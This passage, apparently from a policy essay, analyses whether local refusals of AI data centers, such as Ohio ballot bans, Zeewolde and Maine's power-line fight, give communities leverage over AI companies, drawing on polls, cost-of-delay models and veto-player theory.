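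The country is less united than a score of 40 to one suggests. In Ballotpedia's September count, 31 of 38 measures had reached the ballot through citizens' petitions, and people don't usually collect signatures in towns where they expect to lose. Just over half of the measures were in Ohio, where a single campaign, Conserve Ohio, helped draft many of them. Four of the measures concerned separate parcels in Wilmington. Some of the bans were preemptive and may not have stopped any project.

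Opponents have had less success with larger electorates. A proposed amendment to Ohio's constitution would have banned data centers above 25 MW, but its backers didn't collect the 413,487 signatures they needed by July 1. They hope to try again in 2027.

### Meta's withdrawal from Zeewolde

A local dispute over a data center in the Netherlands became national within months. Meta wanted to build on about 166 hectares (410 acres) of farmland at Zeewolde, a small town east of Amsterdam. The municipal council approved the zoning in December 2021. Opponents objected to the loss of farmland and to a foreign company using so much of the country's renewable electricity. In the March 2022 council elections, a local party that opposed the project won the most seats. Meta paused its plans that month and abandoned them in July.

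The voters had help that American towns seldom get. The Dutch state owned part of the land, and members of parliament pressed it not to sell. In February 2022, the national government froze new permits for hyperscale data centers and later confined such centers to two areas in the north. The election in Zeewolde probably hastened Meta's decision, but we can't tell whether it would have been enough on its own.

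Meta lost the Zeewolde site but could still expand elsewhere. Its Hyperion campus in Louisiana covers more than six times as much land as the company wanted in Zeewolde. The Dutch government, however, decided where in the country such buildings may go, which no town could have done, and it answered for that decision to voters nationwide.

### Whom these decisions represent

Local refusals are consistent with national polling. Gallup found in 2026 that about seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data center in their area. *Voters across the country reject data centers* (Whalen, 2026) cites a University of Massachusetts Amherst poll in which only 11 percent would support one. Opposition also comes from both parties. Among politicians who had publicly opposed large projects in their districts by early 2025, Data Center Watch counted 55 percent Republicans and 45 percent Democrats.

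Opinion seems to have hardened quickly. In September 2025, 44 percent of Americans told another pollster they would welcome a data center nearby, according to Fortune (2025). But answers depend on the question asked. A 2025 survey by Airedale, which sells cooling equipment to data centers, found that 45 percent expected a positive effect on their community and 19 percent a negative one.

Few people decide these votes. Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted earlier in 2026 to require public approval for large tax-incentive districts, by 2,710 to 1,371. Wilmington's signature threshold was 35 percent of turnout at the last election for governor, so only about 3,200 people voted in that election. At a similar turnout, about 1,600 people could decide whether a $6 billion project goes ahead. That is still far more than the few who sit on a council or speak at its hearings, and holding these votes on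 the day of a national election probably brought in people who would never attend a planning meeting.

People who vote against a nearby data center may still want data centers built elsewhere. Data Center Watch cites a survey in which most Americans supported building them in general but were skeptical of projects in their own communities. If every town acted on that skepticism, the country would get no data centers, even though most people wanted some.

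A company can also get approval to build when most towns are opposed. Suppose 20 towns have suitable sites, and each has a 90 percent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one agrees, and the company may need only one. Refusals elsewhere would then have no effect on how much computing power the company owns. Local decisions therefore don't reliably produce what the national majority wants, whichever side it is on.

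Many people affected by a local decision have no vote in it. Electricity customers across a region may pay for a campus's power lines, or benefit if the campus shares the cost of the grid. Construction workers often live in another county. People who use AI for their work might want more computing power and lower prices, while others fear losing their jobs to it. A town's residents have little claim to decide for these other people just because they live beside the site, which is one reason some members of Congress prefer a national moratorium.

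Residents also don't usually vote with the AI companies' power in mind. Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, used a language model to sort 798 Reddit posts about data centers and then grouped the opponents' arguments by topic. Of these arguments, 43 percent concerned resource use and scarcity, and 34 percent concerned secretive or disputed siting. Another 13 percent expressed general political opposition to data centers, and only 8 percent concerned political and corporate accountability. Reddit users aren't a representative sample of the country, but Data Center Watch also found mostly local motives, such as utility bills, water, noise and property values.

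A refusal made for these reasons is just as valid, but it is poor evidence of what the public thinks about concentrated AI power.

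## When a refusal gives leverage over an AI company

A town that cares only about noise can still have leverage over an AI company, because the harm a refusal does to the company doesn't depend on the town's motives. If that harm is large, premise 3 holds. Premise 4 also requires the town to ask for something that matters beyond the site, and to get it.

### The most a developer would concede

Suppose a developer needs a town's approval and the town says no. The developer can wait for the board to change its mind or lose an election, build somewhere else, or offer the town something. It has no reason to offer more than the cheaper of the other two options would cost:

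maximum concession = the smaller of (monthly cost of delay × months of delay) and (extra cost of the next-best site)

The town will usually get less than this, partly because a developer knows its own costs far better than a part-time county board does.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, models a 100 MW AI data center over a 12-year life to estimate the cost of delay. In the United States, the center would bring in nearly $200 million a month in revenue at full capacity. A three-month delay would cost it about $178 million, and a one-year delay about $550 million. These costs are well below the revenue missed during the delay because most of that revenue still arrives later, and because the chips, the most expensive part, typically come at the end of construction. The paper relies mainly on public data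 and treats the trends as more reliable than any single figure.

Multiplying by ten gives a rough estimate for a one-gigawatt campus of $1.8 billion for three months and $5.5 billion for a year.

### With and without another site

If the town had adopted a one-year moratorium and the developer's next-best site wouldn't get power until two years later, moving would cost the developer more than waiting. It would therefore concede up to $5.5 billion to start now. In a town of 5,000 people, that is $1.1 million per resident. It is also only about 5.5 percent of what the campus is worth over its life, so the company would probably rather pay than abandon the project.

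If a county 20 miles away also wants the campus and could open its site three months later at the same cost, the maximum falls to $1.8 billion, however long the town holds out. If the developer applied in both places from the start and the county's site is just as far along, the only extra cost might be a $20 million water main.

| Next-best site | Cost of waiting a year | Extra cost of moving | Most the developer would concede |
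|---|---|---|---|
| Gets power two years later | $5.5 billion | More than $5.5 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Opens three months later | $5.5 billion | $1.8 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Equally ready, but needs a water main | $5.5 billion | $20 million | $20 million |

A town also loses leverage if someone else, such as a developer or a state official, can end its refusal early. When Saline, Michigan, settled a lawsuit brought by its developer, it got $14 million for local purposes, which is about what a gigawatt campus would lose from one day's delay by Carnegie's figures. Officials in Hood County, Texas, rejected a six-month moratorium after a state senator urged the attorney general to prevent it, according to Resilience's *How local communities are challenging Big Tech data centers* (2026).

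### Why towns do better together

Suppose five towns have equally good sites, and a campus anywhere else would open three months later. A town that asks for $100 million will lose the project to one that asks for $90 million, and another town can undercut that. If all five insisted on the same terms, they could ask for as much as $1.8 billion in total. But such a pact is fragile, because a town that quietly accepts less gets the whole campus and its tax revenue.

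A state can prevent this by setting terms for all its towns. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that losing typical state tax incentives would cost a 100 MW data center $338 million over its life, and that doubling its electricity price would cost $441 million. Either would cost less than a year's delay. A state that could get a campus running a year sooner than its rivals could therefore abolish its tax breaks and still be the company's best choice. Many states have instead offered tax breaks. Georgia estimates that it lost $2.5 billion to data center tax breaks in a single year, according to figures from the subsidy tracker Good Jobs First cited in NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026).

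### What communities have obtained

In a community benefits agreement, a developer promises a town or local groups specific benefits in return for their support or acceptance. In *The Case for Building Data Centers in Your Community*, Bauschard suggests asking for school funding, cheap or free electricity for nearby homes, and environmental limits with inspections and penalties. He thinks that communities can't prevent construction but have "enormous" leverage over its terms. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a company that knows it can build whatever the town does has little reason to offer anything.

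Bauschard's stronger point is that nobody can move a finished data center. Once a company has sunk billions of dollars into a site, its next-best option is terrible, so the local government's power over taxes and utilities becomes a much greater threat. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner reports that a developer in Williston, North Dakota, ignored residents until the county commission voted unanimously to cut off its electricity. Sensible developers therefore try to fix their taxes and zoning by contract before they build, as Amazon did in King George County, Virginia. A town that signs such a contract gives up most of its later leverage, so it needs to get what it wants before signing.

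Some towns get benefits without refusing anything. The same article reports that a developer in Ellendale, North Dakota, held open meetings before construction began and bought wind power that would otherwise have gone unused, which cut local electricity costs by $5 million in a year.

Paying for power lines is a cheap concession for the companies compared with a delay. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, identified 130 transmission projects that regulators approved in 2024 in seven eastern and midwestern states solely to connect data centers. NationofChange reports that the projects cost about $4.3 billion and that utilities spread more than 95 percent of this across all their customers. The average project cost $33 million, while even a three-month delay would cost a 100 MW data center $178 million.

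In July 2026, Virginia's utility regulator ordered Dominion Energy to develop a way of charging large new customers for the lines and substations it builds specifically for them, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *‘Capital alone no longer clears a site’*. In March, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others had signed a White House pledge to build their own energy infrastructure and keep the cost off household bills, according to RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*. The pledge is weaker than the order because the companies' promises on power aren't legally binding, as TechSpot's *Survey finds Americans worry about AI data centers* notes. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Big Tech’s Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* also argues that communities can't effectively verify such commitments.

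The audit that the governor of Texas ordered in August requires developers to disclose their electricity needs, water use, public incentives and ownership. It covers more than 474 gigawatts of requests to connect to the grid, about 90 percent of them for data centers. The ownership records could help regulators see who controls new compute. Lichtenberg reports that the investment bank Morgan Stanley expects the audit to disrupt schedules in the near term but not destroy demand.

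Opponents have also won environmental concessions, including permits and pollution controls for gas turbines and, in Santiago, a promise of cooling that uses less water. None of these gives anyone outside the company a say in how it trains its models, who may use them or what they may do.

### Terms on AI itself

Money isn't the main obstacle to such terms. If independent audits of a company's models cost $50 million a year, they would cost $600 million over 12 years, well below the $1.8 billion the company might concede to avoid a three-month delay.

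The applicant is often a developer that plans to lease the building and can't make promises about a tenant's models. Zoning law also limits what officials may demand, and even if they could demand an audit, they would have trouble enforcing it. A town can measure noise at the property line, but it can't check what happens in a training run. The AI company also has reason to prefer paying cash, since a rule about its models would bind its whole business for the sake of one site, and the next town might want a different rule.

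The town also has little incentive to demand audits. If audits protect 340 million Americans, a town of 5,000 receives 1/68,000 of the benefit. It could instead ask for a concession that helps its school. Voters might still choose audits out of public spirit, but they would be giving up a local benefit mostly to protect people elsewhere.

Opponents' stated reasons fit this pattern. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026) asked people for their reasons in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned the drain on resources, with 18 percent naming water and 18 percent naming energy. Fourteen percent expressed a negative view of AI itself, and 13 percent raised specific concerns about AI. Masley, a blogger who defends data centers against what he considers exaggerated environmental claims, points out that the last two groups may overlap. Between 14 and 27 percent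 of opponents therefore mentioned AI.

Other surveys differ on how much AI contributes to opposition to data centers. In Heatmap polling, opposition to a nearby data center rose from 42 percent in August 2025 to 75 percent a year later. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* found a 12-point rise over four months in 2026, during which Americans' views of AI barely changed. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* tested two wordings, and mentioning AI made very little difference to local opposition. But in ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development*, a survey for a technology think tank, most people supported data centers when told they were for uses such as online banking. The pollster concluded that opposition reflects growing concern about AI in general.

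*The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, goes further and argues that people start from distrust of AI, technology companies and big money, then latch onto water or noise as a reason. That would explain why correcting a claim about water use seems to win over so few of them. This account is plausible but hard to test, and it lets any commentator decide what opponents really mean. The written answers are better evidence of what opponents would ask for in a negotiation.

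Distrust of AI doesn't necessarily produce leverage over it, either. Morgan Stanley separates complaints that a developer can address by changing the project, such as water use, from "societal objections" that it can't. Residents who worry about wells may drop their objection once the company changes its cooling system, while those who would reject a data center on any terms may block it but have nothing to offer the company in exchange for a concession. To win terms on AI, a town needs people who care about how companies develop it and would accept the data center if they got those terms. None of these polls measures how many such people there are.

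### Do refusals reach the right computers?

Towns could also restrain AI companies by refusing to host them. Masley doubts that this works, although he shares the fear that AI could enable an extreme concentration of power. He has the impression that big AI companies mostly go somewhere else rather than fight local opposition. He adds that they spend little of their revenue on countering the backlash, which suggests to him that it doesn't worry them much. But an affiliate of the AI industry's super PAC spent heavily in Ohio before the November votes, which is some evidence that the backlash does worry them.

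A commenter in *NIMBYism as an AI governance tool?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares using zoning against AI companies to trying to make Elon Musk homeless, because they would just pay more or build elsewhere. The AI Now Institute campaigns against data centers, yet it largely agrees about relocation. Its *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes developers responding to local moratoriums by targeting neighboring districts with weaker protections. One project moved across the state line after meeting opposition in Memphis. Only building elsewhere defeats the town, however, because a company that pays more is making a concession.

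Masley also thinks that refusals affect the wrong data centers. He estimates that companies train their most capable models at "maybe a dozen" campuses, and he knew of none that had yet been blocked locally. Other data centers mostly run finished models for customers. If towns block those, AI becomes slower and more expensive for the public while the training runs that worry him continue. He adds that a few gigantic campuses are relatively easy to watch, so pressure to spread the computers among smaller buildings would make it harder to know where companies train powerful models.

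Training and public use are less separate than this suggests. A company short of compute can ration its customers, whose payments help fund the next model, or slow its research. Blocking data centers that serve the public will therefore probably slow training somewhat after a few years. Training campuses have also gone untouched partly because companies choose sites where they expect to get permission, and they will need new sites for the campuses that replace today's.

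Whether it makes sense to restrict public use of AI depends on which kind of power people fear. A coup needs relatively few copies of a strong model, so restricting everyone else's AI wouldn't prevent a coup and might increase the plotters' advantage. Replacing workers takes far more computing, so limits on running models make sense for people who fear losing their bargaining power.

### Five to ten hours

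Masley cites an estimate by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, that a one-year ban on new data centers in a single state probably delays AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. Even that estimate assumes that companies build none of the blocked data centers elsewhere, which Masley considers unrealistic.

Masley doesn't give the calculation behind the estimate, but a simple model shows what could produce it. Assume that AI progress depends only on the world's stock of compute, and that this stock triples every year. A stock of 1 unit then grows to 3, and 2 of those 3 units are new. If a state would have hosted a share *x* of the new compute and all of it disappears, the world ends the year with 3 − 2*x* units. The delay is the time it takes to grow from there to 3:

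delay in years = ln(3 ÷ (3 − 2*x*)) ÷ ln 3

| Share of the world's new compute that disappears | Delay to AI progress |
|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 5 hours |
| 0.2 percent | 11 hours |
| 2 percent | 4.5 days |
| 20 percent | 7 weeks |
| 75 percent | 7.6 months |

On these assumptions, Narayanan's figure fits a state that would have hosted 0.1% to 0.2% of the world's new compute, which could describe Vermont but surely not Texas. Narayanan may instead have had a more typical state in mind and assumed that much of AI progress comes from better algorithms, which would shorten every delay in the table. Either way, a ban in one small state hardly matters, but a ban in a state with a large share of construction could matter a hundred times more.

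The last row roughly represents the whole United States, which hosted around 75 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Even there, the model's 7.6 months is an upper estimate, because chips meant for an American campus could be installed abroad. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated that a very large data center takes two to three years from planning to completion. A company that loses a site at the permit stage would therefore also have a year or more to find another before it needed the computers.

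### Scarce power and spreading bans

A developer can relocate easily only if it has another suitable site, and electricity is much harder to find than land. Morgan Stanley projects that US data centers will be 38 gigawatts short of power between 2026 and 2028 unless companies find new ways to get it quickly. It estimates that a grid connection already takes five to seven years in some regions. If a developer has been promised a connection in one county, a neighboring county that would welcome the project but has no connection to offer is a poor substitute. The town's position is then closer to the $5.5 billion case than to the $20 million one.

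Much of this leverage belongs to whoever controls the utilities, which may not be the town. In April 2026, the water authority in Ypsilanti, Michigan, imposed a one-year halt on new water and sewer services for data centers. Resilience reports that the halt blocks a project of the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory, the federal nuclear weapons laboratory. But companies can avoid the wait for the grid by generating their own power, building beside nuclear plants, or converting former Bitcoin mines that already have a power supply.

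Bans also become more effective as they spread, since each one removes an alternative site. By August 2026, Heatmap had counted more than 530 counties and municipalities that restricted or banned data centers. The country has more than 20,000 counties and municipalities, so most remain open, but a statewide ban or moratorium would close many at once. A bill in Oklahoma would halt new construction until November 2029. Morgan Stanley finds that opposition grows faster than a project's size, and it advises developers to stay below regulatory thresholds, such as New York's 50 MW, where they can. An operator of small data centers can follow that advice much more easily than a company planning a gigawatt campus.

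If the whole country refused, the next-best site would be abroad. Phillips-Robins and colleagues rank the United States second among ten countries for the value of a new data center, behind the United Arab Emirates. A one-year delay would drop it to fifth, behind Finland, Canada and India as well. They warn that the war with Iran could hurt the Emirates' position. *The American People Really Hate Data Centers* calls it "way worse" to have the chips in the Gulf than in the United States, and making a company subject to an authoritarian government would hardly check concentrated power. Masley makes an exception to his argument for a national moratorium combined with strict export controls, which would keep the chips from going overseas when construction moves there.

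### From local fights to national rules

A local refusal might also matter because it draws attention. In a June 2026 poll, 49 percent of respondents supported a moratorium on new data centers and 16 percent opposed one, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). Only 8 percent of those who opposed data centers knew of one near their home. So most opponents are reacting to something other than a data center nearby, and they can vote for members of Congress, who have far more authority over AI than a zoning board does.

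In response, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium in the spring. In August, Representative Josh Riley of New York introduced the Fair Data Act, which would make data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need. Riley's bill, like the White House pledge, addresses electricity costs but not the companies' control over AI. Morgan Stanley doesn't expect a federal moratorium, because one would weaken the United States in its competition with China.

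Masley worries that the fight could even keep better laws from passing. Voters may see a politician who supports a moratorium as tough on AI, and then see a bill to regulate the most powerful models as unnecessary. From the left, Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) calls blocking data centers a "tempting shortcut" and says the real challenge is democratic oversight of how AI develops. Astra Taylor's point that a proposed building brings opponents together partly addresses this worry, since people who have already organized are easier to recruit for a second cause.

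The Annenberg surveys offer a small test of whether opposition to data centers increases demand for AI regulation. In the summer of 2026, 68 percent of Americans said that the government had done too little to regulate AI. Politicians could use a majority that large, but the share was the same as in the spring, even though many more people had turned against local data centers in those four months.

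## The charge that vetoes serve incumbents

Some critics think that when people refuse a data center, usually believing they are standing up to a powerful company, they mostly help incumbents. Incumbents are people or firms that already hold the asset or position with which new building would compete. The critics argue that an unrepresentative minority dominates public hearings, that companies use vetoes against their competitors, and that a shortage of sites enriches whoever already owns one.

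### Fukuyama's vetocracy

Critics of vetoes often use the term "vetocracy," which comes from the political scientist Francis Fukuyama. In an essay for The American Interest, he defined it as the process by which American checks and balances make "collective decision-making based on electoral majorities extremely difficult." He mainly compares the United States with Britain, where civil servants draft the national budget under the cabinet's instructions and the House of Commons usually accepts or rejects it within a week or two. An American president only proposes a budget. The actual one comes out of months of bargaining in congressional committees, where lobbyists can press one member after another.

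Fukuyama was writing mostly about Congress and the courts, but he also describes the Port of Oakland's plan in the 1970s to dredge its harbor for larger container ships. Several federal and state agencies had to approve the project, and opponents went to court over successive plans to dispose of the toxic mud. The port didn't get its final plan until 1994, at many times the original cost. Fukuyama wants agencies to have enough authority to settle such questions themselves, so that fewer end up before judges. He doesn't conclude that government should stop regulating.

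Rinehart (2024), in *How the Vetocracy Paralyzes Progress*, thinks Fukuyama used "vetocracy" too narrowly and extends it to neighbors, rival businesses and local planning boards. This changes the complaint somewhat, because Fukuyama objected to minorities thwarting an elected majority. When Ohio towns voted to ban data centers, local majorities made the decision, although a statewide majority might have decided differently.

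### Why an extra veto protects whatever already exists

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis showed that giving one more person a veto either shrinks the set of changes that every veto holder will accept or leaves it the same.

Suppose a county caps data centers at 100 MW, and three people must agree to any new cap. Each has a preferred cap and will accept any change that brings the cap closer to it. The county executive wants 400 MW, which is 300 MW above the current cap, so she accepts anything between 100 and 700. The head of the local utility wants 300 MW and accepts anything between 100 and 500. A farmer who lives beside the likely site wants 150 MW and accepts anything between 100 and 200.

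| Who must agree | New caps they would all accept |
|---|---|
| Executive | 100 to 700 MW |
| Executive and utility head | 100 to 500 MW |
| Executive, utility head and farmer | 100 to 200 MW |

If the farmer's favorite were 50 MW, he would accept only caps below 100, and the three could not agree on any change. More generally, someone whose favorite is *x* accepts caps between the current one, *s*, and 2*x* − *s*. A change can pass only where everyone's ranges overlap. Adding another range may shrink that overlap or leave it the same, but can't enlarge it. For example, a fourth person who wants 350 MW would accept everything the original three accept, so giving her a veto makes no difference.

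The same logic applies when the existing rule is bad. Suppose the cap is 1,000 MW and all three people want to lower it. If a data center company that would prefer 1,500 MW also has a veto, the cap stays at 1,000.

Veto points can therefore work for AI companies as well as against them. A veto over construction tends to preserve today's stock of data centers, while a veto over legislation tends to preserve today's fairly permissive rules on AI. Anyone who thinks the companies already have too much power therefore has to get a change in the law past every veto player in Congress. Tsebelis's model also leaves out payment. A developer who can compensate the farmer may get a cap the farmer would otherwise have refused, so the farmer can use his veto to bargain for compensation.

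### Who speaks at planning meetings

Public hearings are supposed to tell officials what residents think. In *Who Participates in Local Government?*, Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2019) studied who uses them. They coded thousands of comments about proposed housing from the minutes of planning and zoning board meetings held in 97 cities and towns around Boston from 2015 to 2017, and matched the speakers to voter records.

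The speakers were older than other voters, had lived in town longer, and were more likely to be men and to vote in local elections. About 73 percent owned their homes, compared with 46 percent of voters. Some 63 percent of comments opposed the new housing and 15 percent supported it. Yet most voters in the area had voted in 2010 to keep a state law that makes affordable housing easier to build. The same researchers conclude in a set of slides, *neighborhood defenders* (2019), that hearings empower a "small, unrepresentative group to block, delay, or shrink housing proposals."

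When the same places moved their meetings online, the speakers were still older, whiter and more likely to own homes than voters in general, so the inconvenience of attending in person doesn't seem to be the cause. The problem also extends beyond Massachusetts. Yoder (2020), in *Does Property Ownership Lead to Participation in Local Politics?*, used property records from California and Texas and found large inequalities in who comments at city council meetings.

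This is strong evidence against treating a hearing as an opinion poll, but weaker evidence that hearings get the answer wrong on data centers. The Boston speakers' views on housing differed from their neighbors', but most Americans oppose an AI data center in their area, so a room full of retired homeowners may well reach the same verdict as the rest of the town. They might still bargain for the wrong things. Homeowners have a reason to ask for a wider buffer of trees, while a renter across town might prefer lower electricity bills.

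The people most clearly missing from a hearing live somewhere else. Families who would have moved into an unbuilt apartment block can't easily defend it, because they don't live there yet. Depp (2026) makes the same point about data centers in *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button*. A data center's future workers, suppliers and customers may not even know that the project would affect them. He is right, but people in other states who fear for their jobs don't attend either, and nobody knows which group would win a vote if everyone came.

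### NextEra and the Maine power line

A veto can also help a rival business. According to Rinehart, a restaurant called Flying Falafel wanted to open in an empty storefront on Castro Street in San Francisco. Gyro Xpress, a nearby competitor, used the city's review process to force a public hearing, and Flying Falafel never got its permit.

The same thing happened on a much larger scale in Maine. In 2018, Massachusetts awarded a 20-year contract for Canadian hydropower to Hydro-Québec and Avangrid, the parent of Central Maine Power. The electricity would cover about 7 percent of New England's annual demand and travel through a new 145-mile line across western Maine. NextEra Energy, the largest builder of wind and solar farms in the United States, also owned a nuclear plant in New Hampshire and an oil-fired plant in Maine, and the new supply could cost it tens of millions of dollars a year.

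*Inside a clean energy titan's fight to kill a climate project* (Storrow, 2024) recounts how NextEra fought the line for nearly six years. The company argued in Massachusetts that the contracts didn't meet the state's clean energy requirements, and in Maine that regulators had failed to consider the effects on woodland and on other renewable projects, but it lost both cases. Its nuclear plant also needed a new circuit breaker before the grid could take the hydropower, and NextEra asked federal regulators to ensure it was compensated for the lost operating time. The regulators made Avangrid pay for the upgrade but not for the lost revenue, and NextEra appealed.

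Other parts of the campaign were secret. In April 2018, consultants working for NextEra set up a group called Stop the Corridor. It arranged for opponents to attend municipal meetings, ran advertisements and helped other groups draft comments to state and federal agencies. Officials who thought they were consulting the public were therefore partly hearing from a competitor. Shortly before that year's elections, the consultants also created a company called Alpine Initiatives, which gave $150,000 to the Maine Democratic Party four days later because the consultants thought Democrats were more likely to oppose the line. Alpine made no other transactions in the 14 months it existed. Stop the Corridor then paid field workers to help collect signatures for a 2020 referendum, which Maine's highest court struck down before the vote.

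In November 2023, the Maine Ethics Commission (2023) voted 5–0 to approve settlements with both groups, which had failed to register as political committees. Alpine agreed to pay $160,000 and Stop the Corridor $50,000, without admitting guilt. The settlements refer only to "the client." But a campaign finance report attached to one of them lists a $95,726 payment from a NextEra subsidiary, and a lawyer for Stop the Corridor confirmed to the commission that both groups had the same client. NextEra replied that it was not a party to the settlements and that they contained no finding of wrongdoing on its part.

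Opponents got another question onto the ballot in November 2021, and this time NextEra spent openly. It gave $20.20 million of the $27.64 million raised to stop the line, and two other power plant owners, Vistra and Calpine, gave almost all the rest (Ballotpedia, 2021). The line's supporters raised $71.97 million, about $428 for each vote they received, but lost by 243,943 votes to 168,143 (Ballotpedia, 2021).

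Construction stopped, but Avangrid had already spent $450 million. In August 2022, Maine's highest court ruled that voters couldn't take away a right to build that had already vested, and it left a lower court to decide whether Avangrid had done enough work in good faith to acquire one, CommonWealth Beacon reported. A jury decided 9–0 in April 2023 that it had, according to the Associated Press (2023). Work resumed that year, and the line began commercial operation on January 16, 2026. It cost $1.65 billion, according to *Avangrid commissions $1.65bn US-Canada hydropower HVDC line* (Largue, 2026), up from an original estimate of $950 million. Storrow attributes most of the increase to inflation, though finishing earlier would have avoided some of it. Massachusetts electricity customers have to cover the extra cost of the delay, according to another CommonWealth Beacon article.

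Eight days after the line opened, Quebec limited its exports because it needed the electricity at home during a cold snap. The flow largely stopped until January 26, and for more than a day New England sent more power to Canada than it received, according to *New transmission line connecting Hydro-Quebec to ISO-NE begins commercial operations* (Peterson and Peterson, 2026). One cold weekend is weak evidence about a 20-year contract, but opponents who doubted the line's benefits were not simply inventing objections on NextEra's behalf.

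NextEra lost almost every ruling but may still have come out ahead. If the line would have cost it $30 million a year, a figure used only for illustration, a two-year delay was worth $60 million, about three times what it spent on the 2021 vote. The two fines together came to about 1 percent of that spending, too little to deter much.

Plenty of people opposed the line for their own reasons, and it would be wrong to conclude that NextEra bought the result. WBUR (2021) described the vote as a "decisive rebuke" to Central Maine Power, the state's largest utility. The Sierra Club, which denies coordinating with NextEra, thought New England should build its own renewable energy. The line's backers raised more than twice as much as its opponents, and they too had spent undisclosed money, according to The Maine Monitor. NextEra seems to have found a real grievance and paid to make it effective.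 Nobody can say whether the opponents would have won without the money.

AI companies could do the same to one another. A company with a finished campus benefits if a rival's is late, and a neighborhood group may not ask who is paying its consultants. This is an inference from motive, though, and the Maine case involved only energy companies. In that case, Avangrid's spending gave it a property right that held despite the referendum votes of almost 244,000 people, so a data center company that expects a ballot campaign has good reason to start building before the vote.

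### Who profits from a shortage

The last objection is the most awkward for anyone who hopes that refusals will limit concentrated AI power. Depp argues that moratoriums protect existing data centers from new competitors and favor companies large enough to wait, lobby, sue or move. He writes that a policy meant to restrain the technology giants "may become Big Tech's best moat." Jacobin makes a similar argument from the left, warning that a moratorium would probably worsen the concentration of wealth that its supporters want to stop. Depp offers no data for his claim, but some exist.

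Owners of data centers are doing well. JLL's *Data center demand exceeds expectations* (2026) reports that rents have risen almost 70 percent since 2020, about 9 percent a year, and that landlords can expect large gains when old leases expire. *The Rate Hike Lands Where the Lease and the Loan Disagree* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Digital Realty, one of the biggest landlords, renewed large leases at rents 66.7 percent higher. The property firm CBRE (2026) found that asking rents in the main US markets rose 4.3 to 8.3 percent in the first half of 2026, depending on the amount of space. Tenants had already leased four-fifths of the capacity under construction, and the rest would meet about six months of demand.

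These figures don't show that local vetoes caused the gains. Rents were rising at about the same pace for years before the recent wave of refusals, and the wait for electricity would have produced a shortage anyway. But CBRE now ranks local approval alongside power in importance when companies choose a site. Oddly, asking rents for the largest tenants rose by just 1.5 percent in Northern Virginia, where only 0.2 percent of space is vacant, and didn't rise at all in Silicon Valley. CBRE says there were too few deals to move the price.

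The clearest winners are landlords rather than AI companies. Lichtenberg reports that Morgan Stanley considers local opposition less of a threat to Digital Realty and its competitor Equinix because their data centers average only about 5 to 10 MW. The bank sees more risk for the gigawatt campuses planned by hyperscalers and by younger companies that rent out AI computing. Hyperscalers account for about 65 percent of demand, so they pay the higher rents, but they will also own and occupy 40 percent of the capacity under construction in North America, up from 20 percent in the 2010s, according to GlobeSt (2026).

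Smaller cloud companies have more to fear. CBRE reports that owners increasingly prefer tenants with strong credit, so in a shortage a three-year-old company ranks behind Microsoft. But smaller companies can still get space. In 2026, investors bought $5.7 billion of high-yield bonds, which pay more because they carry more risk, to finance a 430 MW campus in Sullivan County, Indiana. Its only tenant is Fluidstack, which rents computing power to AI developers.

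Depp's point about waiting is also plausible, but it is also an inference. A hyperscaler with applications in ten counties can lose six of them and still grow. A start-up whose only project is in a county that adopts a one-year moratorium may find that its lenders lose patience before the moratorium ends.

This suggests that a shortage helps large owners against small rivals, but it doesn't show that a shortage would concentrate AI more than continued construction would, because construction has been concentrating it too. By Epoch AI's estimates, the five largest owners' share of the world's compute rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025. If the total grew eightfold over that time, roughly what tripling every year would produce, then every 100 units at the start became 800 by the end. The five owners went from 63 units to 568, so they acquired 505 of the 700 new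 units, or 72 percent. A complete halt to construction would freeze their share at about 71 percent, while more construction on the same pattern would push it toward 72 percent. Their share might still rise slightly during a halt, because new chips would have to go into existing buildings, and the same five companies own many of those.

The AI industry's spending before the Ohio votes is some evidence against the claim that moratoriums protect incumbents, since companies that expected to profit from them would be unlikely to pay to defeat them. But the best-known backers of the industry's super PAC include OpenAI's president, and OpenAI would lose from a compute shortage because it rents most of its compute. Its opposition is little evidence of what Amazon or Google would gain.

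The scarcity argument also applies to only some kinds of concentrated power. A halt may well protect the leading firms from competitors but leave them with less total computing. Someone who mainly fears monopoly should worry about the effect Depp describes, but someone who mainly fears that workers will lose bargaining power might accept a more secure Google in exchange for a slower transition.

### *Abundance* and the cost of review

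The journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson turned the complaint about vetoes into a political program in *Abundance* (2025). They argue that much of America's scarcity of housing, clean energy and public transport is a choice. The reformers of the 1960s and 1970s had good reasons to make building harder, because governments were building highways through city neighborhoods and factories were polluting rivers. But the procedures they created slow a solar farm or a railway as readily as a refinery. Californians voted for a high-speed rail line in 2008, and it still doesn't carry passengers. Klein and Thompson want liberals to judge government by what it delivers, and to accept that this means giving fewer people the power to block projects.

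Their argument applies directly to data centers, because a veto can't relieve a shortage. If a campus and a town are competing for the same electricity, refusing the campus protects the town's supply for now, but only new power plants and lines would give both enough. Depp also notes that a moratorium doesn't add generators.

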